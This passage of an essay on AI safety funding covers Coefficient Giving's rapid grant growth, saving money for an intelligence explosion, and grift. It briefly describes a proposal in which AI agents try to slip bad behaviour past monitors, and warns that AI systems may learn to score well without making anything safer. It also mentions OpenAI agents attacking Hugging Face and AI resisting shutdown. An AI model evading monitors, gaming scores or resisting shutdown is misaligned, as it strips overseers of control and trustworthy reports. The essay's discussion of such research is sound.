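A group that can't hire can still buy computing power. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* very roughly guesses that safety researchers could use $100 million of it a year. Researchers outside AI companies mostly told the author that they weren't short of computing power, while those inside said they got a lot of value from having huge amounts. The author suspects the outsiders haven't imagined what they could do with more.

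This is plausible, since people rarely plan experiments they can't afford. Coefficient now encourages some of its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets. But a commenter under *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut off from being considered effective altruism* would give very little extra charitable money to compute-heavy experiments, because AI companies already run many and, in the commenter's view, they don't address the central difficulty of alignment. In any case, $100 million a year is only 1% of the $10 billion fund.

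AI labour could absorb far more funding. Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a particular job, a funder can pay for as many equally skilled copies as it likes without having to search for them. If AI systems could do most safety research, the shortage of researchers would no longer limit the field.

*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by an employee of Apollo Research, proposes a way to start. The author takes short timelines to mean that funders should aim to spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years, and doesn't think ordinary grants can reach that. The proposal has three stages:

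| Stage | Total | For staff and overheads | For computing and AI models | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million | More spending produces measurably better results |
| Expansion | $14 million | $4 million | $10 million | Results keep improving with little sign of levelling off |
| Full scale | $108 million | $8 million | $100 million | – |

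Over the three stages, 89% of the money goes to computing and AI models. This would nearly reverse Coefficient's usual pattern, in which more than 80% went to salaries.

One use would be to improve monitors, programs that watch an AI agent for dangerous behaviour. Some AI agents would try to get bad behaviour past the monitor while others tried to catch it, and each side would learn from the other. The results are easy to score, so researchers could run very many attempts without reading each one.

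Easy scoring is also the plan's main weakness, because AI systems may learn to score well without making anything safer. The author accepts that this could happen and says a funder should then stop the programme. A commenter added that $100 million is a noticeable share of all the money for preventing AI catastrophes, so a high score ought to mean that the project has solved a noticeable share of the problem. Funding in stages limits the potential loss, since the funder risks only $19 million before deciding on the largest grant. But it doesn't help if everyone believes a misleading score, so some of the early money should pay outside experts to look for flaws in the scoring.

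AI capabilities are changing quickly. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* said AI systems couldn't yet automate safety research, and the $100 million proposal found them surprisingly weak at generating good research ideas. But Cotra said in February that AI was already greatly speeding up the work of safety researchers she knew. These judgements can go out of date within months so, as Cotra also recommends, a funder should keep testing which parts of its grantees' work AI can do, rather than rely on a general impression.

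AI labour may also become available in some fields before others. Cotra worries that AI could become excellent at mathematics and some technical safety research while still making terrible mistakes in grantmaking and policy. A funder might then have a nearly unlimited supply of researchers in a few subjects but no more grantmakers than before. It could still spend a lot by making a few very large grants in those subjects, but someone would have to choose those grants well.

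Outside funders might not be able to buy the best AI labour. A company with a large lead could keep its strongest model for its own use, or charge an enormous price because it would rather use the chips to train a better one. Cotra suggested hedging against high prices by holding shares in AI companies or owning chips, which a foundation could rent out until it needed them. But it would still need permission to run the best models on its chips. She guessed that companies would still sell access at the start of crunch time, because several were close competitors, but she was very unsure what would happen after that.

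AI companies will have much more AI labour than any foundation, and they all plan to use some of it for safety. Cotra's biggest worry is that they won't use enough. In her example, a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers assigns only 100 of them to safety. If she is right, outside money could matter a lot, because a foundation that bought the equivalent of another 100 workers would match the company's own safety effort.

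### Saving the money for later

If AI labour is going to be so useful, perhaps funders should spend much less now. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that progress speeds up enormously. They make this case in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an episode of their organisation's informal podcast about early research. They think investments that pay off in such a world might grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that AI workers would remove the problem of hiring.

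Manifund's August 2026 reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that MacAskill's draft suggested a large donor might give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks 30% to 50% would be better. A $10 billion fund would give away $500 million under MacAskill's figure and $3 billion to $5 billion under Manifund's. If the field's capacity grows 50% a year, Manifund's range is roughly what the field could use in three years, and MacAskill's figure is about a tenth of that.

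Manifund mainly argues that everyone else's money will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion now might provide half of this year's funding. If the donor waits until that money grows to $10 billion, other AI wealth will also have grown tenfold, and the gift will be a small share of $1 trillion in annual funding.

The comparison is a bit unfair, because $1 billion is half of this year's AI safety funding, while the trillion seems to cover every cause. If a tenth of the trillion went to AI safety, the saver would provide about 9% of AI safety funding. That is still far less than half, so the argument holds, but less strongly.

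The disagreement is about how quickly the value of a dollar falls. Suppose a dollar does 8 units of good today. If saved, it grows to $10, but there is only a 50% chance that anyone can use it in time. If each later dollar does 2 units of good, saving is better, with an expected value of 10. If each does only 1 unit, because so much other money has arrived or the best opportunities have gone, the expected value is 5 and spending now is better. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the estimate of a tenfold return is also very uncertain.

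Manifund also objects that if donors wait until AI can run a foundation and then hand it hundreds of billions of dollars, humans will already have lost much of their influence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is harsher in a passage quoted under the EA Forum version of the reply, where he says that by then we will either be dead, have lost already, or be winning with plenty of money around. His list omits the possibility that matters most to MacAskill, that humanity survives but the future could still be much better or much worse. A commenter on the same post suggested that MacAskill cares more about that difference than about survival, which would make late money look more useful to him.

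MacAskill himself worries that good philanthropy at a large scale may depend on trying things in the real world one after another, a process that no amount of AI labour could speed up. If so, a foundation that had spent only 5% of its money would enter the intelligence explosion with very little practice. He and Davidson also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

Saving makes most sense for money the field can't use well yet. Saving for later is a poor reason to leave good projects unfunded today, especially when the plan depends on AI companies selling their best models at an affordable price during a period that might last six months.

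### More money now, or more capacity now

MacAskill distinguishes between making ordinary grants, investing to give more later, and spending now on the ability to give faster and more effectively when it matters. He thinks the third will often look best. Manifund replies that this kind of spending is much like ordinary grantmaking, because ordinary grants also help organisations grow and help funders learn what works.

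They overlap, but a funder can still choose between them. A grant for one more policy report may produce little besides the report. If the funder instead uses the money to pay an experienced manager, or to persuade a researcher at an AI company to supervise newcomers, the field can use more money next year.

Suppose our fund spends $200 million of its first $1 billion on managers, mentors and grantmakers, and that this raises the growth of the field's capacity from 50% a year to 100%. The table shows how much the fund can spend on other safety work before transformative AI arrives:

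| Time until transformative AI | Nothing extra for capacity | $200 million for capacity, works within a year | $200 million for capacity, takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 2 years | $2.5 billion | $2.8 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 3 years | $4.75 billion | $6.8 billion | $5.3 billion |

If AI arrives within a year, the fund should have spent everything on work that was ready to start. With three years left, it does better to invest in capacity, even if the benefits appear slowly. The doubling is invented, and a funder might spend the $200 million without making capacity grow any faster. The nearest thing to a real test is Coefficient's attempt to grow quickly between 2024 and 2026.

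## Coefficient Giving's growth from 2024 to 2026 as a test

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The most optimistic version of the $10 billion example assumed that the field's capacity doubles every year, and Coefficient's commitments have grown faster than that.

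If the field could use only a fixed amount of money well, Coefficient should have run out of grants that met its standard, yet it says it is still finding many that excite it. This is probably the best evidence available, but it comes from the organisation that chose the grants, and most of the money was given too recently to have produced much.

### Why 2024 was slow

Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, admitted that Coefficient had been too slow to expand its funding for technical AI safety and was "now playing catchup." It had committed roughly $50 million to technical research in 2024, and about half of its technical team's spending that year went to tests of what AI agents can do.

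He blamed the delay on trouble hiring qualified senior people and on disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. When Ajeya Cotra decided to give up the technical portfolio in 2024, Coefficient looked for a senior outside expert to replace her but did not find one. Peter Favaloro took over late that year. Coefficient's staff had recognised early that AI security, which includes preventing the theft of trained models, was important, but nobody there was clearly responsible for it.

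The hiring problem was a shortage of grantmakers, so it is weak evidence of how much money researchers could have used. The disappointing grants might mean that the field couldn't turn money into useful research, or that AI models were still too weak for the most useful experiments. Berger leaned towards the second explanation and thought Coefficient had been too slow to notice that better models were making technical work more valuable.

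If he is right, some of the growth since 2024 used capacity that already existed. Suppose the field could have used $300 million from Coefficient in 2024 at its usual standard. Then $132 million of the $183 million increase in 2025 would have used existing capacity, and only $51 million would have needed new capacity. A rise to $1 billion is much harder to explain this way.

### What the figures count

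The totals cover technical AI safety, security and field-building. Coefficient's staff have also published smaller figures for the technical team alone, which differ slightly from one another. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on that team, reported $40 million for 2024 and expected more than $140 million for 2025 in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million and $157 million. A fellowship listing, MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, gives more than $150 million for 2025. Mendel wrote before 2025 ended, and the other differences look like rounding.

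Using the letter's figures, and assuming that all the technical team's grants count towards the total, the growth divides up like this:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical team | $46 million | $157 million | 3.4 times |
| Rest of the total | $122 million | $194 million | 1.6 times |
| Total | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1 times |

The technical team accounts for about 60% of the increase. So Coefficient grew fastest in the area where Berger thought it had been leaving good work unfunded, which fits the idea that it was partly catching up.

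Other published totals cover different sets of grants. An earlier edition of Manifund's bulletin reached $400 million for 2025 by adding up the public grants of two Coefficient funds. In a spring 2026 hiring post, Coefficient Giving forecast around $1 billion for AI safety and biosecurity together. Its later forecast of more than $1 billion excludes biosecurity, which had already received more than $150 million that year when Coefficient published the forecast.

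### What Coefficient changed

In early 2025 the technical team published a detailed call for proposals and simplified how it approved the resulting grants. Berger had expected the team to give out at least $40 million through the call. The call helped the team make more than 200 grants that year, so many people were ready to propose work once asked.

In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Founding new organisations takes a lot of staff time per dollar spent, and he was willing to accept slower growth that year if it meant having larger organisations to fund in 2027 and 2028. Two months later Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone.

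That spring George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate led a project to speed up Coefficient's grantmaking. Staff cut the sign-offs on a typical grant to one. They also shortened their investigations and dropped steps that were causing delays, especially for grants clearly above the bar. Coefficient also encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for higher salaries. Most of the grants above $20 million that its catastrophic-risk teams have ever made date from 2026.

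Two other changes were meant to produce better projects to fund. Coefficient ran Project Tailwind, the public call for founders led by Fugate, because it thinks many people, especially at AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. Claire Zabel set up a team to work out what Coefficient should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, whereas its other AI teams plan for a range of timelines.

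Coefficient approved funding for Jacob Tsimerman's institute in twelve days. It also moved quickly on Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which went from a first conversation to a confirmed $160 million in six weeks.

Both were unusually easy to check, though. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, had been chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute and worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Tsimerman had just won the Fields Medal. Coefficient has shown that it can move fast for people with outstanding records, but it would presumably take longer to evaluate an unknown founder with a strange idea.

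### Whether each dollar still does as much good

Mendel made the most important claim about quality. He said the technical team had roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year, and that the team thought the mix of more and less cost-effective grants had barely changed. On that view, the extra money had gone to excellent projects as well as to ones that only just qualified for funding.

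This is surprising, because in the earlier example of five projects, doubling the budget from $20 million to $40 million cut the average from 9 units of good per project to 6.5. But a new grantmaker can bring a similar list of projects in another subject. If the funder spends the second $20 million on the best two projects from that list, the average stays at 9.

Something like this may have happened at Coefficient. Another of its grantmakers commented that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and theory. The grantmaker also thought the team was neglecting several other areas of similar size because nobody on it knew them well.

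Mendel also gives a good example of a grantmaker creating a project. The researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 for computing power for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try something more ambitious. They founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically checking software, and later raised money from investors at a high valuation. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. The investors were presumably judging whether Theorem would make money, so the valuation doesn't measure whether its work makes AI safer.

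The claim is weak evidence. Mendel made it in a recruitment post when the team had three grant investigators, so "tripled" may mean that the team grew from one person to three. Many of the 2025 grants were only months old, too new for anyone to know what they had achieved, so he must mostly have been comparing how promising the grants looked when the team made them.

People outside Coefficient might rate the same grants differently. One commenter, who had criticised Coefficient publicly and then had three calls with its staff, thought most of its grantmakers didn't understand the hardest parts of alignment well enough to recognise the best work on them. The commenter still thought Coefficient was capable of funding such work, and had sent it about ten suggestions for people to recruit. If the commenter is right, the team could have missed the most valuable projects in both years and still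 estimated that its impact per dollar had held steady.

The claim also doesn't cover 2026. In 2025 the technical team grew about as fast as its grants. In 2026 Coefficient is relying more on larger grants, which often means giving more money to an organisation it already supports. That organisation's next $30 million could easily be less useful than its first $10 million, and finding new subjects doesn't prevent this.

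### Five large grants

Five of the 2026 grants add up to about $358 million, more than a third of a billion-dollar year:

| Recipient | Amount | Main purpose | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Alignment research, partly done by AI | $52 million is conditional |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Expanding its research on controlling AI | Two years |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Data and tests that track AI progress | Three years |
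| Kairos | $50 million | Bringing new people into AI safety | Two years |
| Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Introducing mathematicians to AI safety | Initial grant |

Stan's figure of $36 million for Redwood, published in early September, is about half the amount Coefficient gives. It would match one year of the new grant, or it may refer to a different grant.

Resolution is the most revealing case because it was brand new. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), it was established in June and announced the money in the second week of July. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. Making part of a large grant conditional is sensible when the organisation may not be able to use all of it.

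But Resolution's founders already worked in the field, on the British institute's alignment team and at Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. More researchers from both places joined them. The British team had run the Alignment Project, the government-backed fund for outside research. The grant has therefore moved some experienced people from one part of the field to another.

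This may still be worthwhile. Resolution pays well above the usual rates at charities and universities, and it plans to give its researchers much more computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty researchers each did 4 units of good a year in their old jobs and now do 6. The move adds 40 units a year, a third of the 120 that Resolution could report. If their old employers can replace them, the move adds more.

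Tsimerman's institute is more clearly an attempt to enlarge the field. According to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026), it will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who build advanced AI. Ten million dollars would be about $333,000 per professor for one group of 30, though the money may cover more than one semester. The field gains lasting capacity only if some of the professors keep working on AI safety afterwards. Tsimerman is the institute's scientific director, but he has taken leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, so somebody else will probably have to do much of the organising.

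Large grants also move work from the funder to the recipient. Redwood will receive at least $35 million a year. If each employee cost $500,000, including overheads, that would pay for 70 people, or 35 people and $17.5 million of computing power. Coefficient can approve such a grant in a single decision, but Redwood has to find the people, choose the experiments and check the results. If Redwood lacks enough good managers, faster grantmaking just moves unspent money from Coefficient's account to Redwood's.

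### Commitments come before spending

A commitment often covers several years. The grants to Redwood, Epoch and Kairos total $188 million, but if the three organizations spend the money evenly over the grant periods, it comes to about $83 million a year.

The same delay affects the totals. Coefficient hasn't published an average grant length, but suppose grantees spend half of each year's grants that year and half the next. They would then spend about $260 million in 2025, $676 million in 2026 and, even if Coefficient's commitments stopped growing, $1 billion in 2027. Their spending in 2026 would be about two thirds of that year's commitments, and they would still have to find good uses for roughly another $325 million a year.

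Longer grants can also make growth look bigger than it is. If a funder replaces one-year grants with two-year grants of the same yearly size, its commitments double in the first year, but its grantees do no extra work that year. Some of the rise to $1 billion may come from committing money for more years at once.

### Early signs from grantees

Kairos is the best-documented case of a grantee growing. It runs SPAR, a research training programme, and supports university groups and workshops. It had three staff in January 2026 and twelve when it announced its grant later that year, and it wants eighteen by the end of December. If it reaches eighteen, at least fifteen of them will have been there for less than a year. Penrose expected this kind of growth to strain experienced managers.

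Even if all eighteen people earned $270,000, the top of the advertised range, salaries would take up less than $5 million of the $25 million a year. Kairos can spend the rest on things like workshops, student groups and a new programme to help people start organisations, so it can use far more money than you would expect from its small staff.

The pool of people to train also seems to be growing. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people. Kairos says many of the extra applications are weak, but the number of strong ones has also risen, though more slowly. Many applicants said recent AI news had prompted their interest, so funding doesn't explain all of the increase.

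Kairos also thinks newcomers are becoming useful faster. It once estimated that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. If that is right, the field can add people in time to matter even on quite short timelines. But the estimate covers only roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants, and Kairos attributes much of the change to people taking bigger risks, such as dropping out of university, which also leaves them with more to lose if the funding stops.

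Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. It used an AI agent to search for them and then checked each one by hand, which is better than a survey. Some would have found such jobs anyway, and most of this happened before the $50 million arrived. The count is therefore better evidence of why Coefficient might trust Kairos than of what the new money has achieved.

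Berger's favorite long-run example is MATS. Coefficient first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year with around 100 people in each, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A small grant can therefore lead to a large increase in capacity, but the growth took about six years, which is longer than many funders now think they have.

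Epoch says less about its hiring, but it plans to roughly triple its capacity. Coefficient's new grant is more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years, and raises its support from less than $8.5 million a year to almost $23 million. If Epoch's plan succeeds, its capacity will have grown about as fast as its funding from Coefficient. Redwood's best-known recent work is its part in investigating how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This is evidence that Redwood deserved more money, but it doesn't show what more money achieves.

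Nobody seems to have published an independent comparison of Coefficient's grants before and after it sped up, though one would be fairly easy to run. Coefficient could randomly pick 30 completed grants from 2024 and 30 from 2026, and ask outside researchers to score the results without telling them the year. The scores would be rough, and the researchers would recognise some of the projects, but a large drop in quality should still show up. The newer grants might not finish until 2028, which is a long wait for anyone who expects transformative AI by then.

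The conditional $52 million may provide an earlier sign. Coefficient should end up paying it if Resolution hires the people it wants and needs the extra computing power. If most of the money is still unpaid in two years, the shortage of people was probably harder to fix than Coefficient hoped.

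## Whether more money lowers the quality of projects

Coefficient's technical team roughly tripled its grants in 2025 and thought each dollar was still doing about as much good. Quality could easily fall in a field growing this fast. Some of the extra money will go to slightly weaker projects, which is often fine. But plentiful money can also attract people who only pretend to share the funder's aims, lead sincere people to design plans around how much they can spend, and pull good staff out of better projects.

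### Weaker projects that are still worth funding

In the earlier example of five projects, a bigger budget lowered the average value of a project but raised the total good, so the funder made no mistake. A weaker project is a bad choice only if the money and the people could have done more good elsewhere, now or later.

The Long-Term Future Fund may have made a poor grant in July 2022, when it gave a small games studio $100,000 for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. Almost two years later, *Review of past grants* (2024) found no trace of the game. The fund manager who had evaluated the application replied that money had been at its most plentiful then, that good projects had been extremely hard to find, and that they probably wouldn't make the grant now. Another manager believed the studio had put in the hours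 it promised, so this looks like an honest failure.

By 2023 the fund was short of money and turning away people it wanted to support. The same $100,000 would have paid for two or three average-sized grants. Lowering the bar when money is plentiful makes sense only if the funder is right that it will stay plentiful.

### People who feign the funder's aims

In April 2022, with FTX's money pouring in, CitizenTen's pseudonymous forum post *The vultures are circling* passed on accounts of what people in the field call grift. Some people said they had got grants by pretending to care about a cause, and CitizenTen had also heard of online groups devoted to gaming the application process.

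Ben Kuhn argued a month later that grift was the biggest risk of spending freely. If grifters took half the money, the rest would still do half as much good, which is a modest loss when the best projects are many times better than ordinary ones. But Kuhn expected the grifters' share to grow, because he had watched how large companies decay. People who care only about getting ahead usually rise faster than people who also care about the company's goals. Once promoted, they prefer colleagues who won't expose them, and they control what their own bosses hear. A friend told him that senior staff had signed a memo against promoting a manager they considered hopeless, but the manager got the promotion in the next round anyway.

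Honest people find such places unpleasant and leave, so Kuhn thought that without countermeasures the share of grifters would end up close to 100%. He gave no figures for how fast this happens. Suppose a field starts with 10 grifters and 90 honest people, and each year the number of grifters grows by 20% while 10% of the honest people leave. Grifters make up 21% of the field after three years and just over half after eight. At these invented rates, someone who expects transformative AI in three years should worry about grift, but not much about Kuhn's worst case.

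One reply to Kuhn was that people may win a first grant by saying the right words, but they need results to get another. They either produce good work, in which case their motives hardly matter, or lose their funding. This is partly convincing, but when someone asked for examples of AI safety organisations that had lost funding over poor results, commenters named only two. One commenter said there were others that weren't public.

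How much renewals help depends on how many bad projects get through at the start. Suppose evaluators accept 80% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones. Then news of the funder's wealth spreads, and it receives 400 more bad proposals but no more good ones:

| Proposals | Good grants | Bad grants | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 good, 70 bad | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| 30 good, 470 bad | 24 | 47 | 34% |
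| 30 good, 470 bad, rushed evaluators | 21 | 94 | 18% |

The rushed evaluators have five times as much to read, and accept 70% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. Even evaluators who stay as accurate as before now make mostly bad grants. If the funder can pay for all 71 proposals these accurate evaluators accept, the 24 good projects still go ahead and the main loss is money. If it can pay for only 31 and picks among the 71 at random, it funds about ten good projects instead of 24.

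A low acceptance rate doesn't protect against this. When the extra proposals arrive, the acceptance rate falls from 31% to 14%, so the funder looks pickier even though its grants have become much worse. The FTX Future Fund's rejection of more than 95% of applications to its open call is therefore only weak evidence that the bar was still high, though MacAskill cited it to show this in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022). Likewise, the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report gives an acceptance rate of 37% between January 2022 and April 2023, which doesn't necessarily mean the fund was careless.

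The example is pessimistic because it assumes that money attracts only bad proposals. Kairos says it is getting more strong applicants as well as more weak ones. To keep 77% of its grants good, the funder would need about 200 good proposals alongside the 470 bad ones.

Suppose that after a year the funder renews 90% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones. The share of good projects then rises from 34% to 70%, and Kuhn's critics are mostly right. If results are so hard to judge that the funder renews 60% of the bad projects instead of 20%, the share rises only to 43%. A funder can probably tell within a year whether a training course or a software tool is any good, but judging a new theory of alignment in that time is much harder.

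Nobody seems to have measured how common grift is in AI safety. CitizenTen admitted to relying on hearsay and thought sincere applicants still far outnumbered insincere ones. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (jenn, 2025) points out that FTX collapsed before people had worked out what so much money does to a community that relies on trust, and warns that Anthropic money could make the old problems worse. *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* (2026), a response to Ransohoff's estimate of the coming wealth, asks whether it was wise to announce so publicly that billions were on the way.

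These posts show little beyond the fact that people are worried. Outright fraud may well be rare. One of Kuhn's readers described a milder problem that seems more likely, in which the person keenest on self-promotion among ten sincere people ends up with the most influence.

### Plans designed to use up money

Checking applicants' motives doesn't help when sincere people start from the wrong question. Oliver Habryka, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, posted part of an internal memo about this under MacAskill's essay. He worried that he had begun asking which plans could absorb all the new money instead of which were most likely to work, and that this had made him worse at solving the problem.

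Suppose three researchers have an idea that would cost $1 million and has a 20% chance of working. They know funders want bigger proposals, so they turn it into a 30-person institute that costs $15 million. They now spend most of their time hiring and managing, and the chance of success drops to 10%. Nobody has lied, and a funder with too few grantmakers may welcome the chance to place $15 million in one decision.

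MacAskill argued that when money is plentiful, a project that can grow may do more good in total than a more cost-effective one that can't. So an expensive plan can be worth funding if the extra spending improves the work. A funder could ask applicants what they would do with a tenth of the money, and fund the smaller version if it is more likely to succeed.

Habryka also expected that within five years somebody might be working full-time on how to get money from particular people in EA. Academics in competitive fields had told him that about half of the lunchtime talk in their laboratories was about impressing committees and getting ahead. A commenter replied that studying a funder can be good, because a health charity that wants GiveWell's recommendation may have to change how it works and gather better evidence. That is true when the funder has a good way to test a project's results. Nobody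 can count the disasters an AI safety project prevented, so an applicant who studies the funder closely may mostly learn what the funder likes to hear.

In 2022 Habryka very tentatively thought that scaling up wasn't worth it. Four years later he launched Lightcone Commons, whose evaluators value each additional amount of funding separately, so an applicant can't get $15 million just by having one excellent use for the first million.

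### Better-paid jobs at weaker projects

Money can also do damage when everyone is honest and has a sensible plan. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Abraham Rowe (2026) writes that while he was leaving his job to start a charity, which he and others thought was where he could do the most good, people kept offering him jobs that paid far more than he needed and had no clear benefit for the world. The offers tempted him, and he felt that the community was quietly telling him he was making a mistake. This is one person's experience, and Rowe says he may be wrong to worry, but others in his position have probably taken the better-paid job.

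A company that pays staff more than its rivals do usually has customers who value what it sells, but a charity can pay more simply because its donor is rich. If the charity hires someone away from more valuable work, its funder sees a gain while the field loses, unless the old employer can find a good replacement.

A funder can find out which of these is happening by asking where a group's new staff came from. It can also help its best grantees keep their staff by funding higher salaries, which make it harder for weaker groups to outbid them. Coefficient has encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for such funding.

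### The risk of spending too little

MacAskill accepted most of these worries. He thought easy money might keep a mediocre project going when its staff would do more good elsewhere, since bad charities, unlike unprofitable companies, often survive. He praised No Lean Season, a development charity that shut itself down after a trial found less impact than the charity had hoped for. He also shared George Rosenfeld's concern that money could influence what people believe.

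But MacAskill thought it more likely that EA would fail by doing too little. People criticise organisations that make mistakes, but rarely criticise anyone for not founding one. To show how much failure a funder should tolerate, he imagined one that makes 100 grants of $100,000 each, 99 of which achieve nothing. The other reveals a way to spend $100 million that is 20% better than the last dollar the funder would usually spend. That improvement is worth an extra $20 million, twice the cost of all 100 grants.

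The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the funder recognises the success. If the funder overlooks it half the time, the expected gain falls to $10 million and the programme only breaks even. If the funder mistakes a failure for a success, and puts $100 million into something 20% worse than its usual last dollar, it loses $20 million. The approach also takes time. MacAskill imagined deciding after two years whether to expand a project, which leaves one year to benefit if transformative AI is three years away.

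His best example of excessive caution relied on Bankman-Fried's fortune, which was gone six months later. People had once told him that $70,000 was too optimistic an estimate of what a Giving What We Can pledge was worth, but he calculated that this fortune alone made the average pledge worth $2 million. Funders can still miss enormous successes, but they can also celebrate one too early.

### What happens to start-ups when money is plentiful

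Venture capitalists have much better data than charities on whether plentiful money leads to bad choices. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) studied 12,285 American start-ups that first received early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004, and followed them until the end of 2010. They compared firms first funded in busy quarters, when investors were backing many start-ups, with firms first funded in quiet ones.

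Moving from a fairly quiet quarter to a fairly busy one (the 25th to the 75th percentile) raised a firm's chance of going bankrupt from 20% to 35%. But among firms that went public, those from the busier quarter were worth about $54 million more on the day they listed. The successful firms from busy periods also had more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that investors were backing riskier firms and not just worse ones, because if investors had only become careless, the successes should have been no better than before. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot markets, everything that would have been funded before still gets funded, and so do some more radical ideas.

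Busy periods might simply be times when there are more exciting technologies to invest in. To test this, they looked at money raised earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and university endowments often invest in buyout funds and venture capital together, so a good year for buyouts can leave venture capitalists with more to spend even if start-ups have no better ideas. The effect was larger when they used only the variation in venture funding predicted by buyout fundraising, which suggests that the money itself changed what investors chose.

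This is encouraging for AI safety funders, with some large qualifications. The bigger successes came mainly from experienced investors, those who had made at least five investments in the previous two years. Less experienced investors had more failures in busy periods too, but their successes weren't clearly bigger. That is worrying for a field that is hiring new grantmakers as fast as it can.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also did not show that start-ups from busy periods were better investments overall. They found that these start-ups were less likely to go public than those from quiet periods. The average firm in their data was worth about $300 million when it went public, so an extra $54 million is a rise of 18%. If 13 firms in 100 would normally go public, a fall to 11 would cancel that gain.

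Start-up investors can lose only what they put in, but as MacAskill pointed out, there is no such limit on the harm that a project meant to improve the world can do. A funder that takes more risks may therefore fund bigger disasters as well as bigger successes.

### How past AI safety grants turned out

The best outside check on early AI safety grants is small and old. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched for public evidence of what 23 grants had achieved after at least two years:

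| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, though Sempere couldn't tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors.

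Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%, which he found a bit disappointing but thought might be about right for a fund meant to take risks. The share of the money that went to projects that met expectations could be anywhere from 41%, if every grant with very little information failed, to 76%, if they all succeeded. Sempere later found that some of the grantees he had little information about had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

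These grants date from before the boom, so they can't show whether the boom lowered quality. A similar review of grants from 2022 would help a lot, but nobody seems to have published one. Several commenters on *Review of past grants* complained about how little evaluation there had been, and one fund manager agreed, citing a lack of time.

Sempere also noticed that people who had already done similar work did much better. A commenter on jenn's post suggested building on this by asking applicants to show that they have already done something new about the problem, reasoning that the best opportunities are often untested, and that these are the hardest to evaluate and the easiest to game. This requirement would probably put off many grifters, since pretending to care is easier than doing three months of useful work. But it favours people who can afford to work for nothing, so a funder that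 adopts it should also offer small grants for the first attempt.

Manifund rates its own record more favorably. In 2023 its regrantors gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, part of which later joined Resolution, the group with the $160 million grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* treats the early grant like a share in a start-up and values it at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million total cost of Manifund's regranting. Manifund was raising money and chose which successes to present. More importantly, it measures success by how much another funder later gave. The later grant shows that Timaeus impressed Coefficient, but it is weak evidence that the work was good, because a skilled grifter could also raise more money.

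A better measure would be whether anyone outside the field uses the work. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) tries to predict whether a named outsider will take a public action requiring real commitment, based on a project's work, by the end of 2028. For Transluce, which builds tools for testing models, a leading AI company or a government institute would have to record using those tools in an official evaluation. The paper acknowledges that this test doesn't suit every project. A project could also pursue the chosen action instead of doing better work. Still, outside use is much harder to fake than enthusiasm in a grant application.

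### The OpenAI grant

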